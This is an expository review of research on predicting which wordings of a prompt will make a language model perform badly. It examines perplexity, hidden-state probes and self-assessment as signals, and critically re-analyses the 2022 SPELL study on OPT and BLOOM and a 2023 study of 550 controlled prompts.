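# Predicting bad prompts from perplexity, hidden states and other pre-execution signals

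## What a pre-execution signal is and what it has to predict

A large language model generates text in reply to a written input, called a prompt. Users can word the same request in many ways, and the wording affects how well the model answers. Since 2022, researchers have looked for ways to predict, before the model answers, which wordings will do badly. They have tried measures of how unexpected the prompt is to the model, the numbers inside the model as it processes the prompt, the model's own assessment of the prompt, and forecasts from separate models. These are all pre-execution signals, which are quantities measured from the prompt, or from the model's processing of it, before the model generates an answer.

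*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) put several wordings of a grade-school arithmetic question to Qwen3-8B, a small model with freely downloadable weights. In the question, John buys four apples at 3 dollars each and two oranges at 5 dollars each, so he spends 22 dollars. The model answered correctly when asked for "the total amount spent when purchasing" the fruit, but failed when the question opened with "Suppose apples cost" and went on to ask what the total would come to if someone bought them. The pair only illustrates how wording can matter, and this model's results in the study look odd. It scored 48.0% on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, whereas *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured 93.2% for the same model, so something besides wording probably lowered its score.

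A query is one request with one intended meaning, and a paraphrase is a fluent rewording that keeps the meaning. The worst prompt is the paraphrase of a query on which a given model scores lowest. The obvious way to find it is to run every paraphrase and grade the answers, which is expensive. Thakur and colleagues tried roughly 13 rewordings per problem and saw the verdict change at least once on 67.2% of problems. One randomly chosen rewording would have exposed only 30% of those cases, and five would have exposed 74%. (Language models alone vetted the rewordings, so these shares are rough.)

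Grading also requires a known answer, which a person asking a question outside a benchmark does not have. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to methods that search for good prompts by scoring candidates on labelled data, which a user with a single query lacks. A reliable pre-execution signal would avoid both obstacles, and software could use it to choose among paraphrases or to warn the user.

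Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though average scores hide most of the effect. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrases and found that average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, taking a majority vote over the wordings of each question left GPT-4.1's accuracy within 0.1 points of the original but changed the verdict on 13.9% of the questions. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compared three styles of paraphrase. The most damaging one lowered the average score by 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Deeper rewrites lower accuracy more. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reshuffling a problem's premises moved GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while fully rewriting the premises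 lowered GPT-5's by a further 11.2. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of 350 logic questions correctly, but got a question and all four of its reformulations right in only 86.6% of cases.

### Perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence that describes the water of Walden Pond as "so beautifully ...", where blue, green and clear are likely continuations but refrigerator is not. To write an answer, the model selects a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The same calculation works on a prompt that a person wrote.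 At each position in the prompt, we can look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of software documentation, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

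Here $X$ is a text of $t$ tokens, and $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given all the tokens before it. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. The average is 1.386, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would also have a perplexity of 4, so one can read perplexity as the number of equally likely options at a typical step. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

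Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so one prompt can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another. It is also an average, so it can hide how unlikely individual tokens are. Three tokens with a probability of 0.25 each also give a perplexity of 4, although none is as unlikely as the 0.125 token in the first text. Min-K% Prob keeps this detail by averaging the log-probabilities of only the least likely k percent of tokens. With k set to cover one token in three, the first text scores −2.08 and the second −1.39. Cao and colleagues borrowed the measure from research on whether a model saw a given text during training, where it is used to gauge familiarity.

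### Hidden states, probes and self-assessment

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the vector of numbers it holds for a token position after each layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is a natural place to look for a signal, because the model has by then processed the whole request. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) recorded the 2,560 numbers that each layer held at this token for each of 444 programming tasks, before the model had written any code. It then labelled each record by whether the model's first attempt passed the task's tests.

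A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict such a label from hidden states. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If it does well on tasks it wasn't trained on, the hidden states carry information about the coming outcome. That information may just be prompt length, which alone predicted success on the programming tasks better than chance. The researchers therefore ran a second version after removing the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that could be predicted linearly from length.

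Self-assessment means asking the model about the prompt in words rather than reading its internals. Cao and colleagues showed a model two paraphrases and asked which would let it give the better response. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour an option for its position. One can also ask a model whether it can answer a query at all. In both cases the model generates a short verdict but does not yet answer the prompt. A trained evaluator is a separate model that learns from prompts with known scores to estimate a new prompt's score from its text.

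### Measuring how well a signal predicts

When the outcome is a graded score, researchers usually report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Cao and colleagues treat absolute values up to 0.3 as weak or no correlation, values up to 0.6 as moderate and anything higher as strong. In small samples, however, a coefficient can pass these thresholds by chance. Their benchmark has eleven wordings per query, and with that few, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation above 0.3 in absolute value more than a third of the time.

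Spearman's coefficient applies the same idea to ranks. For $K$ items without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a signal ranks four paraphrases 1, 2, 3, 4 and their true order is 2, 1, 4, 3. Each rank is off by one, the squared differences add up to 4, and the coefficient is 0.6.

For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, the usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a predictor assigns risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two failures, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two successes, it ranks three of the four failure-success pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, a predictor can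 have a high AUROC even if all its risk estimates are far too high.

Both kinds of measure inherit any faults in the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models under 12 prompt templates that varied the instruction and the answer format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they argue that rigid scoring produced much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when the scoring compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, but only 0.005 when another language model judged whether the answer was right. A predictor fitted to the probability-based scores would mostly learn which templates break the scoring. Some sensitivity remained with better grading. When people marked the answers to 300 questions, 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, but the template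 made a difference for the rest.

### Three targets for a prediction

A forecast that a prompt will do badly can refer to any of three quantities, and predicting one well is weak evidence that a signal can predict the others.

Anyone who applies one instruction to many cases needs to know its average quality over the whole task. Cao and colleagues give the example of an instruction to act as a customer service representative, followed by one complaint at a time, such as a failed sign-in or a failed checkout. The instruction's score is its average over all the complaints. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured this average for six small embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and sorting. They wrote about 40 instructions for each of 11 datasets and obtained one score per instruction and dataset. A developer with a labelled test set can do the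 same, so predicting the average mainly saves computing time. The average also doesn't show how an instruction performs on individual cases, and the best instruction for one complaint may be a poor one for the next.

A query's difficulty is the model's tendency to fail on it however the user words it. Predicting difficulty helps send hard queries to a stronger model or to a person, but it doesn't help the user reword them.

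Cao and colleagues set the target of predicting the worst wording of a single query. They compare paraphrases of equal meaning and fluency, and for one Llama 2 model the scores of the best and worst differed by 45 points on average. Which paraphrase is worst depends on the model and on which paraphrases are compared, since adding another can only lower the lowest score or leave it unchanged.

Predicting difficulty calls for between-query discrimination: telling the queries a model tends to fail from those it tends to pass. Finding the worst prompt calls for within-query discrimination: telling the good wordings of one query from its bad ones. Romanou and colleagues use a standard identity from statistics to measure how much variation there is of each kind. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $D$ stand for the query and $P$ for its wording. Then

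$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term is the variance in average success between queries, and the second is the average variance within a query. Suppose a model passes one query under three of four wordings and another under one of four. The average success rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first term is 0.0625. The variance within each query is 0.1875, so the total is 0.25. Wording accounts for three quarters of that total, and a perfect forecast of each query's difficulty would explain none of the variance due to wording.

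In Romanou and colleagues' data, the share due to wording was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Their variants include typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases. They ran each prompt once, so the share includes random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper bound.

A predictor can score well by recognizing hard queries, even if it can't tell which prompts for the same query will fail. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares such a predictor to a teacher who expects a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who will often be right without watching the student. AUROC usually pools pairs from the same query with pairs from different queries, so a predictor that gives every paraphrase of a query the same risk can score well above 0.5 and still be useless for choosing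 among them. Kirin instead compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, which keeps difficulty equal. Both answers come from the same wording, and the probe reads the first tokens of the model's reasoning, so this tests prediction after the model has started answering. The equivalent test for prompts uses pairs of paraphrases of the same query, one that led to a success and one that led to a failure, and counts how often the predictor assigns the higher risk to the one that failed.

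## Perplexity and accuracy across prompts for OPT and BLOOM (2022)

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, argued that perplexity can separate good prompts from bad ones. They tested two large models, OPT from Meta and BLOOM from the BigScience research collaboration. On AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, the OPT model with 175 billion parameters got 40.9% right when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% right when asked for the most accurate label for the article, a gap that a person reading the two questions would have little reason to expect.

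### The familiarity hypothesis

Their explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that a model performs a task better when the prompt, or something close to it, occurred often in its training data. The intuition is that a sequence the model assigns high probability is more likely to help it retrieve the relevant information.

Gonen and colleagues used perplexity as a stand-in for how often a prompt occurs in the training data. Counting occurrences would be the direct test, but it is difficult because the training text is large (about 180 billion tokens for OPT and about 366 billion for BLOOM) and, for some models such as GPT-3, not public. When they tried counting exact matches, they found very few. Perplexity requires no access to the training data, and it can also be low for a prompt that only resembles common phrases.

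Perplexity is an inexact substitute for frequency, because a text can be predictable without being common. For example, a model can easily predict the end of a repetitive sentence that nobody has written before. A correlation between perplexity and performance would therefore fit the hypothesis without proving that frequency is the cause.

### How they built and scored the prompts

The study covers seven classification tasks and two word tasks (giving a word's opposite and translating single words from English). For each task, Gonen and colleagues started with 4 to 13 handwritten prompts and had GPT-3 paraphrase them, using seven differently worded requests. They then translated the results into eight other languages and back into English, adding eight more languages if that yielded too few new prompts. AG News went from 4 prompts to 23 after paraphrasing and 108 after translation, and the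 final pools held between 94 and 178 prompts. The study ranked the prompts with OPT and BLOOM, so no model ranked paraphrases it had generated.

In the classification tasks, the input comes first, followed by the question and a list of the possible answers. Gonen and colleagues computed the perplexity of this whole text, leaving out the correct answer, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. Their main measure of performance was the average log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer. For a prompt $q$, inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the two quantities are

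$$\overline{\mathrm{PPL}}(q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{PPL}(x_i,q),\qquad S(q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,q)$$

with $N=1000$. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between them across the prompts for a task. For classification, the researchers also report accuracy, taking the class with the highest score as the model's answer. They left accuracy out for the word tasks because the models seldom produced exactly the expected word.

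Gonen and colleagues included the input when calculating perplexity to tie it to the task. Otherwise, the same few very common sentences would rank as the best prompts for every task. Including the input also makes perplexity depend on prompt length. The input's tokens have the same probabilities whichever question follows, so a longer question gives them less weight in the average. Suppose an input has 20 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 4, and two questions of 8 and 12 tokens each average 2. The perplexity is 30.8 with the shorter question and 25.8 with the longer one, although both questions are equally predictable per token. When Gonen and colleagues correlated performance with length instead of perplexity, they found only weak positive correlations, almost none of them significant, so length alone can't explain their strongest results.

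### Strong and weak correlations

The table gives Pearson's coefficient between perplexity and accuracy for the two largest models, along with each model's average accuracy over all prompts for the task.

| Task | OPT 175B: correlation | OPT 175B: accuracy | BLOOM: correlation | BLOOM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | 57.5% | −0.11 | 36.1% |
| DBpedia (text topics) | −0.51 | 46.7% | −0.02 | 6.8% |
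| Emotion (emotions in tweets) | −0.30 | 16.4% | −0.12 | 27.4% |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | 66.4% | −0.54 | 68.1% |
| GLUE CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.04 | 47.7% | −0.12 | 55.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.14 | 86.2% | −0.22 | 89.3% |
| Tweet Offensive (offensive tweets) | 0.18 | 51.3% | −0.16 | 41.6% |

For OPT 175B, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy is strongest on AG News, at −0.77, which means that perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variance in accuracy across the 108 prompts. On the same task, the correlation is −0.81 for OPT 30B and −0.56 for OPT 1.3B. It is only −0.11 for BLOOM, although BLOOM is about as large as OPT 175B and was tested on the same pool of prompts.

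Gonen and colleagues' conclusion that most of the correlations are negative and significant holds for the log-probability of the correct answer but not for accuracy. For the two largest models, 10 of the 16 Pearson coefficients for log-probability are negative and significant at the 5% level, compared with 6 of the 14 for accuracy. By Cao and colleagues' thresholds, 22 of the 28 accuracy coefficients across all four models indicate a weak correlation or none.

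For OPT 175B on GLUE CoLA, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy is near zero, even though the prompts varied a lot in quality. The better half averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for the whole pool, so the worse half averaged about 38%.

On IMDB, the correlation for OPT 175B has the opposite sign from the one predicted. Prompts with higher perplexity had slightly better accuracy and clearly better log-probability of the correct answer (the coefficient for the latter is 0.35 and significant). One possible reason is that some of the lowest-perplexity prompts use common phrasing but ask something different from the task. For IMDB they include "What do you think of the movie?", which asks for an opinion of the film rather than the reviewer's verdict. For Tweet Offensive, where the sign is also the opposite of the prediction, all five ask whether "you" would be offended if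 someone said this. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five lowest-perplexity prompts for Emotion ask how "you" feel, and the correlation there has the predicted sign.

Single-word translation gave the most consistent results. On OPT 175B, Spearman's coefficient was between −0.57 and −0.62 for all nine target languages. On BLOOM it was negative for all 14, though close to zero for Catalan and Japanese. The results for different languages are not independent, however, because their prompts differ only in the language's name. On average, two languages shared 8.6 of their 10 lowest-perplexity prompts on OPT 175B.

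### Quotation marks and noisy prompts

When Gonen and colleagues plotted the translation results, the prompts fell into two clusters, those with quotation marks and those without. The prompts with quotation marks put them around the English word and usually ended with an opening quotation mark for the translation, as in *The word for "dog" in French is "*. These prompts tended to have lower perplexity and better scores than the others.

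Two such clusters produce a negative correlation overall even if perplexity and accuracy are unrelated within each one. Gonen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within the clusters for OPT 175B. Among prompts with quotation marks, the coefficients ranged from −0.28 to −0.38 and were significant for almost all languages. Among prompts without them, the coefficients were weaker and less often significant. The overall Pearson coefficients were between −0.44 and −0.48, so punctuation accounts for only part of the relation. The punctuation may well help for a reason unrelated to familiarity, because a word almost has to follow an opening quotation mark, which raises the probability of the correct one.

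A few garbled paraphrases could also have produced a spurious correlation, because they would have high perplexity and perform badly. The researchers checked the 10% of prompts with the highest perplexity and found most of them usable. For GLUE CoLA, the prompt with the highest perplexity (25.79) was "Is this example correct English usage?" The prompt with the lowest (11.63) asked nearly the same thing, whether the text was an example of the proper use of the English language.

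Outside annotators then removed unreasonable prompts from AG News and the translation task. In translation, Spearman's coefficient on OPT 175B changed by at most 0.02. On AG News, the Pearson correlation between perplexity and the log-probability of the correct answer went from −0.63 to −0.62, while the Spearman correlation weakened from −0.68 to −0.54.

### SPELL

Gonen and colleagues turned the correlation into a procedure for choosing prompts, which they call SPELL (Selecting Prompts by Estimating LM Likelihood):

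1. Write a few prompts for the task by hand.
2. Expand the set with paraphrases from a language model and with back-translation.
3. Compute each prompt's perplexity, averaged over a sample of inputs, for example 1,000.
4. Keep the few prompts with the lowest perplexity, for example three.

SPELL needs example inputs but no correct answers, so it can be used on a new task. Averaged over the classification tasks, the three chosen prompts beat the average handwritten prompt by 1.8 points on OPT 175B and 3.6 points on BLOOM. The BLOOM figure leaves out DBpedia, where the model's accuracy was too low to be informative. The chosen prompts also varied less in accuracy. On BLOOM, their standard deviation averaged 1.31 points, compared with 5.15 for the handwritten prompts. Some of that stability may come from near-duplicates, since the two lowest-perplexity prompts for AG News on OPT 175B differ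 only in "in what section" versus "in which section".

The average handwritten prompt is an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with three random prompts from the same expanded pool would have shown how much of the gain came from ranking by perplexity and how much from paraphrasing.

Later tests of SPELL were less favourable. In *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same seven classification tasks with two smaller models trained to follow instructions. For each task, they compared SPELL's prompts with five longer task descriptions, one from a benchmark and four written by GPT-4. On Mistral 7B, SPELL's prompts were more accurate on four tasks and less accurate on three, and their average accuracy was about 2 points lower. On Starling 7B, they were less accurate on at least five of the seven. Mistral's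 result on GLUE CoLA is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because SPELL's prompts had about half the perplexity of the task descriptions (8.2 against 15.7) but accuracy fell from 61.8% to 43.4%. On AG News, SPELL's prompts had higher perplexity than the task descriptions, yet Mistral was more accurate with them.

Liu and colleagues still found perplexity useful when they combined it with a check on meaning. Their method rewrites a prompt one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest weighted sum of two log-probabilities, one from a model that paraphrases the prompt and one from the model that will do the task. With equal weights, average accuracy rose by 2.64 points on Mistral and 1.85 on Starling. If the task model's weight is too high, the rewrite loses the original meaning. In one of their examples, an instruction to judge the sentiment of a text became a request for the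 remainder when 101 is divided by 10. The rewrite's perplexity was only 4.5, against 78 for the original, which contained a string of random characters.

*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing prompts without labels, on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. Choosing the prompt with the lowest perplexity was not the best method on any dataset, and the chosen prompts did no better on average than the whole pool. These results are for a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, but the trend was similar across ten models. Yang and colleagues suggest that prompt format may explain the difference from the original study. Their own prompts could place the input anywhere, so perplexity also depended on how well the model predicted the input after reading the instruction. The best existing method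 in the comparison favours prompts that lead the model to spread its answers evenly over the classes, but it requires running every prompt first.

### How far the rankings agree

For each classification task, OPT 175B and BLOOM shared an average of 4.2 of their 10 lowest-perplexity prompts and 3.3 of their 10 most accurate prompts. Two random sets of 10 from pools of this size would share fewer than one on average. The models therefore agree somewhat on both measures, but a prompt chosen for one is often a poor choice for the other. Gonen and colleagues conclude that the analysis must be done separately for each model.

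Perplexity rankings agree only slightly more than accuracy rankings here, but the difference is much larger between languages within BLOOM. On average, two target languages shared 7.6 of their 10 lowest-perplexity translation prompts but only 3.7 of their 10 best-scoring ones. Choosing by perplexity would give mostly the same prompts for both languages, even though different prompts work best for each. Perplexity mostly reflects the prompt's English wording and misses much of what makes a prompt work better for one language than for another.

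### Is frequency the cause?

Later work has tested the familiarity hypothesis without relying on perplexity. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, took prompts for 120 tasks, made 26 paraphrases of each and ran them on five chat models. For every prompt they searched FineWeb, a corpus of 350 billion tokens, for the closest text and measured the overlap in wording. Then they computed

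$$\Delta=\mathrm{RL}(P,T_P)-\mathrm{RL}(O,T_O)$$

where $O$ is the original prompt, $P$ is a paraphrase, $T_O$ and $T_P$ are the closest texts to each, and RL is the overlap score. A positive value means that the paraphrase is closer to the corpus than the original was. If familiarity made prompts work, the better paraphrases should tend to have positive values. Wahle and colleagues found no evidence of this, and most paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on their task were no closer to the corpus than the original. The test has limits, since FineWeb is only a stand-in for the models' own training data and even the closest texts usually overlapped by less than half.

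Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, found support for the hypothesis at the level of single words. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite grade-school arithmetic problems ten times in common words and ten times in rare ones. For each problem they kept the versions with the most and least frequent words, provided that three annotators agreed that the meaning had not changed. The common version scored higher on all three models reported: 71.5% against 63.6% for DeepSeek-V3, 68.7% against 60.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and 88.8% against 80.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. All these scores are below what the far smaller Qwen3-8B reached on the same problem set in Faghih and colleagues' tests, so something in the set-up may have lowered them. The study is good evidence that obscure vocabulary reduces accuracy, but because it compares extremes, with one version deliberately written in rare words, it doesn't show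 that frequency can rank several ordinary wordings of a question.

### Single queries, chat models and the worst prompt

The original study predicts an instruction's average quality over 1,000 inputs, not its quality on each input. Two instructions that each lead to 700 correct answers could differ on as many as 600 inputs, with one leading to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. Gonen and colleagues did not rank the wordings of a single query, as Cao and colleagues did in 2024.

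*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) compared the perplexity of mathematics questions with the share of 16 attempts that a model got right. Spearman's coefficient was between −0.17 and −0.23 on six Qwen and Llama models. The questions differed in content as well as wording, and harder questions may contain less predictable text, so this weak correlation doesn't show whether perplexity predicts accuracy across different wordings of the same question.

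OPT and BLOOM were also base models, trained to continue text rather than to follow instructions in conversation. Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other models or tasks. *The language of prompting* (2023) reports that perplexity generally did not explain performance on prompts with the same meaning, in both base and instruction-tuned models.

The study also aimed to find good prompts. It checked whether the highest-perplexity prompts made sense, but not whether they were the least accurate. How well perplexity would identify the worst prompt depends heavily on how strongly it correlates with accuracy. If both followed bell curves, the least accurate of about 110 prompts would be in the highest-perplexity tenth about 80% of the time at the AG News correlation of −0.77, but only about 20% of the time at the Newspop correlation of −0.20, compared with 10%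 by chance.

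## The perplexity claim tested on 550 controlled prompts (2023)

Gonen and colleagues reworded prompts with GPT-3 and back-translation, which could change vocabulary, grammar, length and punctuation all at once. For *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova wrote 550 prompts by hand so they could change one property at a time. They found that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy for some combinations of model and dataset and with lower accuracy for others.

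### One prompt in several forms

The prompts form parallel sets that differ in mood (question, statement or order), tense, voice, modal verb or choice of synonym. The researchers tried them on six datasets. In SST-2 and IMDB, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In RTE and CommitmentBank, it judges whether one text follows from another. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and ARC-Easy has multiple-choice questions. The researchers used three base models (LLaMA 30B, OPT 1.3B and OPT 30B) and two versions of OPT trained further to follow instructions (OPT-IML 1.3B and OPT-IML 30B).

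According to the paper, each prompt's accuracy is calculated from 500 random inputs. The model's answer is the permitted option, such as "yes" or "no", to which it assigns the highest probability. The table shows six forms of one prompt and two models' accuracy on IMDB with each one.

| Wording | Form | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you find this movie review positive? | question | 56.6% | 85.4% |
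| You find this movie review positive. | statement | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Tell me if you find this movie review positive. | order | 60.2% | 82.2% |
| Might you find this movie review positive? | modal verb | 66.4% | 90.3% |
| Must you find this movie review positive? | modal verb | 58.2% | 90.0% |
| Do you find this movie appraisal positive? | synonym | 62.0% | 92.0% |

The statement is almost the best of the six for OPT 30B and by far the worst for OPT-IML 30B, even though OPT-IML's training included IMDB. The researchers call such prompts semantically equivalent, but some differ in literal meaning. For example, "Must you find this movie review positive?" is a question about obligation.

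No grammatical form was always best. Questions and orders usually outperformed statements, but the most accurate prompt for OPT-IML 1.3B on IMDB was a statement, "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie", with 97.6% accuracy. The same prompt scored 51.6% on SST-2, where guessing gives 50%. For OPT 30B on SST-2, replacing "might" with "must" raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 82.9%.

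### Correlations of both signs

Leidinger and colleagues calculated perplexity much as Gonen and colleagues had. The table gives Spearman's correlation coefficient between perplexity and accuracy, with asterisks marking significance at the 5% level. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, the coefficients should be negative.

| Dataset | LLaMA 30B | OPT 1.3B | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 1.3B | OPT-IML 30B |
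|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.23* | 0.27* | 0.11 | 0.49* | −0.02 |
| IMDB | −0.17* | −0.06 | −0.37* | −0.06 | 0.18* |
| BoolQ | −0.02 | −0.21* | 0.22* | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.20* | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.14* | 0.11 |
| RTE | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.28* | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| CommitmentBank | 0.46* | 0.43* | −0.59* | 0.15* | −0.12 |

Half of the 30 coefficients are positive and half are negative. Nine of the 15 significant ones are positive, meaning accuracy rose with perplexity. Choosing the lowest-perplexity prompt would have helped OPT 30B on CommitmentBank but hurt LLaMA 30B on the same dataset.

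This reversal can happen even when two models do badly with the same wording. On CommitmentBank, both OPT 30B and LLaMA 30B were less accurate with prompts containing "entailment" than with those containing "assertion" (46.0% against 67.8% for OPT 30B, and 42.4% against 52.0% for LLaMA 30B). The "entailment" prompts had higher perplexity than the "assertion" prompts for OPT 30B (6.38 against 6.31) but lower perplexity for LLaMA 30B (16.25 against 16.47). OPT 30B scored exactly 46.0% on both "entailment" prompts, which suggests that it gave the same answer to every input. If so, the wording failed because it biased the model towards one answer, which a prompt's perplexity does not directly measure.

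The published scores also contain some noise. All 35 of LLaMA 30B's BoolQ scores for the prompts that vary mood are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 inputs, not 500. With 100 inputs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. One question about film reviews appears in two of the paper's lists, and LLaMA 30B's SST-2 accuracy is 80.4% in one and 66.4% in the other. Random error tends to pull correlations towards zero, so some of the weak ones may understate a real relationship.

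### Length, word frequency and ambiguity

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, but anyone can count a prompt's words or look them up. Leidinger and colleagues tested three such surface features, and none consistently predicted accuracy.

Prompt length correlated significantly with accuracy (Spearman) in 14 of the 30 combinations, nearly as often as perplexity did. Longer prompts were more accurate in five of the 14 and less accurate in nine. For OPT 30B on IMDB, the coefficient was 0.54 for length and −0.37 for perplexity. Because a longer instruction often lowers the average perplexity of the whole text, length may explain part of the correlation between perplexity and accuracy in that case.

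The researchers measured each synonym's frequency by counting its occurrences in a web corpus of 14 billion words, and its ambiguity by counting its senses in WordNet, a lexical database. The paper prints identical coefficients for both features on RTE and CommitmentBank, so those two datasets are best left out. In the remaining 20 combinations, frequency had four significant Spearman correlations, three of them favouring rarer words. Ambiguity had three, two of them favouring words with more senses.

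Some rare synonyms clearly beat common ones. OPT-IML 30B averaged 93.1% on IMDB when the prompts said "commentary" and 88.8% when they said "review", although most film-review instructions in its training used "review". LLaMA 30B did better on BoolQ when asked for the "appropriate" answer (67.2%) than for the "correct" one (62.9%). But rare synonyms did not help every model. On SST-2, OPT 30B averaged 80.8% with "review" and 64.3% with "commentary".

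These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that arithmetic problems written in common words were easier for models than the same problems in rare words. They scored a sentence $x$ of $K$ words by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies:

$$\mathrm{sfreq}(x)=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

Leidinger and colleagues swapped one word in a short instruction, while Lu and colleagues rewrote whole questions in common or rare vocabulary. One unusual but clear word may do no harm, but a question full of them may be hard to follow.

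The benefit also varied by task. The common versions scored about 8 points higher than the rare ones on arithmetic, but only about 2 points higher on commonsense questions. In translation from English, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with the common versions for 99 of 100 languages on a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare version of an arithmetic problem, it solved the common version too. If that held generally, choosing the more common version would never turn a right answer into a wrong one. That would be surprising, since paraphrases changed verdicts in both directions in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

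Wahle and colleagues found that certain types of rewording, such as changes to vocabulary or syntax, improved results even after they controlled for prompt length and variety of vocabulary.

### Why the result differs from the 2022 study

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. By Cao and colleagues' thresholds, most of the Pearson coefficients between perplexity and accuracy in the 2022 study were weak or negligible, as were 26 of the 30 in the 2023 study. The studies differ mainly in the stronger correlations: the strongest in the 2022 study were negative, while three of the four stronger Pearson coefficients in the 2023 study were positive. All three were for OPT-IML models, and the corresponding Spearman coefficients were close to zero, so a few extreme prompts probably produced the positive Pearson coefficients.

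A narrower range of wordings can explain why many of the 2023 correlations are weak. Among Gonen and colleagues' prompts for GLUE CoLA, the highest perplexity was more than twice the lowest. For OPT 30B on CommitmentBank, the average perplexity of each type of prompt in the 2023 study lies between 6.30 and 6.42, though individual prompts must vary more than that. If the underlying relation is linear and equally noisy throughout, narrowing the range changes a correlation $r$ to

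$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the new standard deviation of perplexity divided by the old one. A correlation of −0.70 would shrink to −0.19 if the prompts' perplexities varied only a fifth as much. It would never become positive, however, so the narrow range can't account for LLaMA 30B's 0.46 on CommitmentBank.

The choice of models is a weaker explanation. Both studies tested OPT 1.3B and OPT 30B, and in the 2023 study their coefficients on the same dataset are 0.43 and −0.59. Instruction tuning doesn't explain the reversals either, since six of the nine significant positive Spearman coefficients belong to base models.

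The tasks probably matter more. IMDB is the only dataset the studies share, and the 2023 study has no counterpart to AG News, where the relation was strongest. Some of its tasks were also too hard for some models. OPT 1.3B averaged 27% to 29% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives 25%, and no property of the wording can predict accuracy well if a model is mostly guessing. On BoolQ, OPT-IML 30B scored 72.0% with no instruction, higher than its average for any type of instruction.

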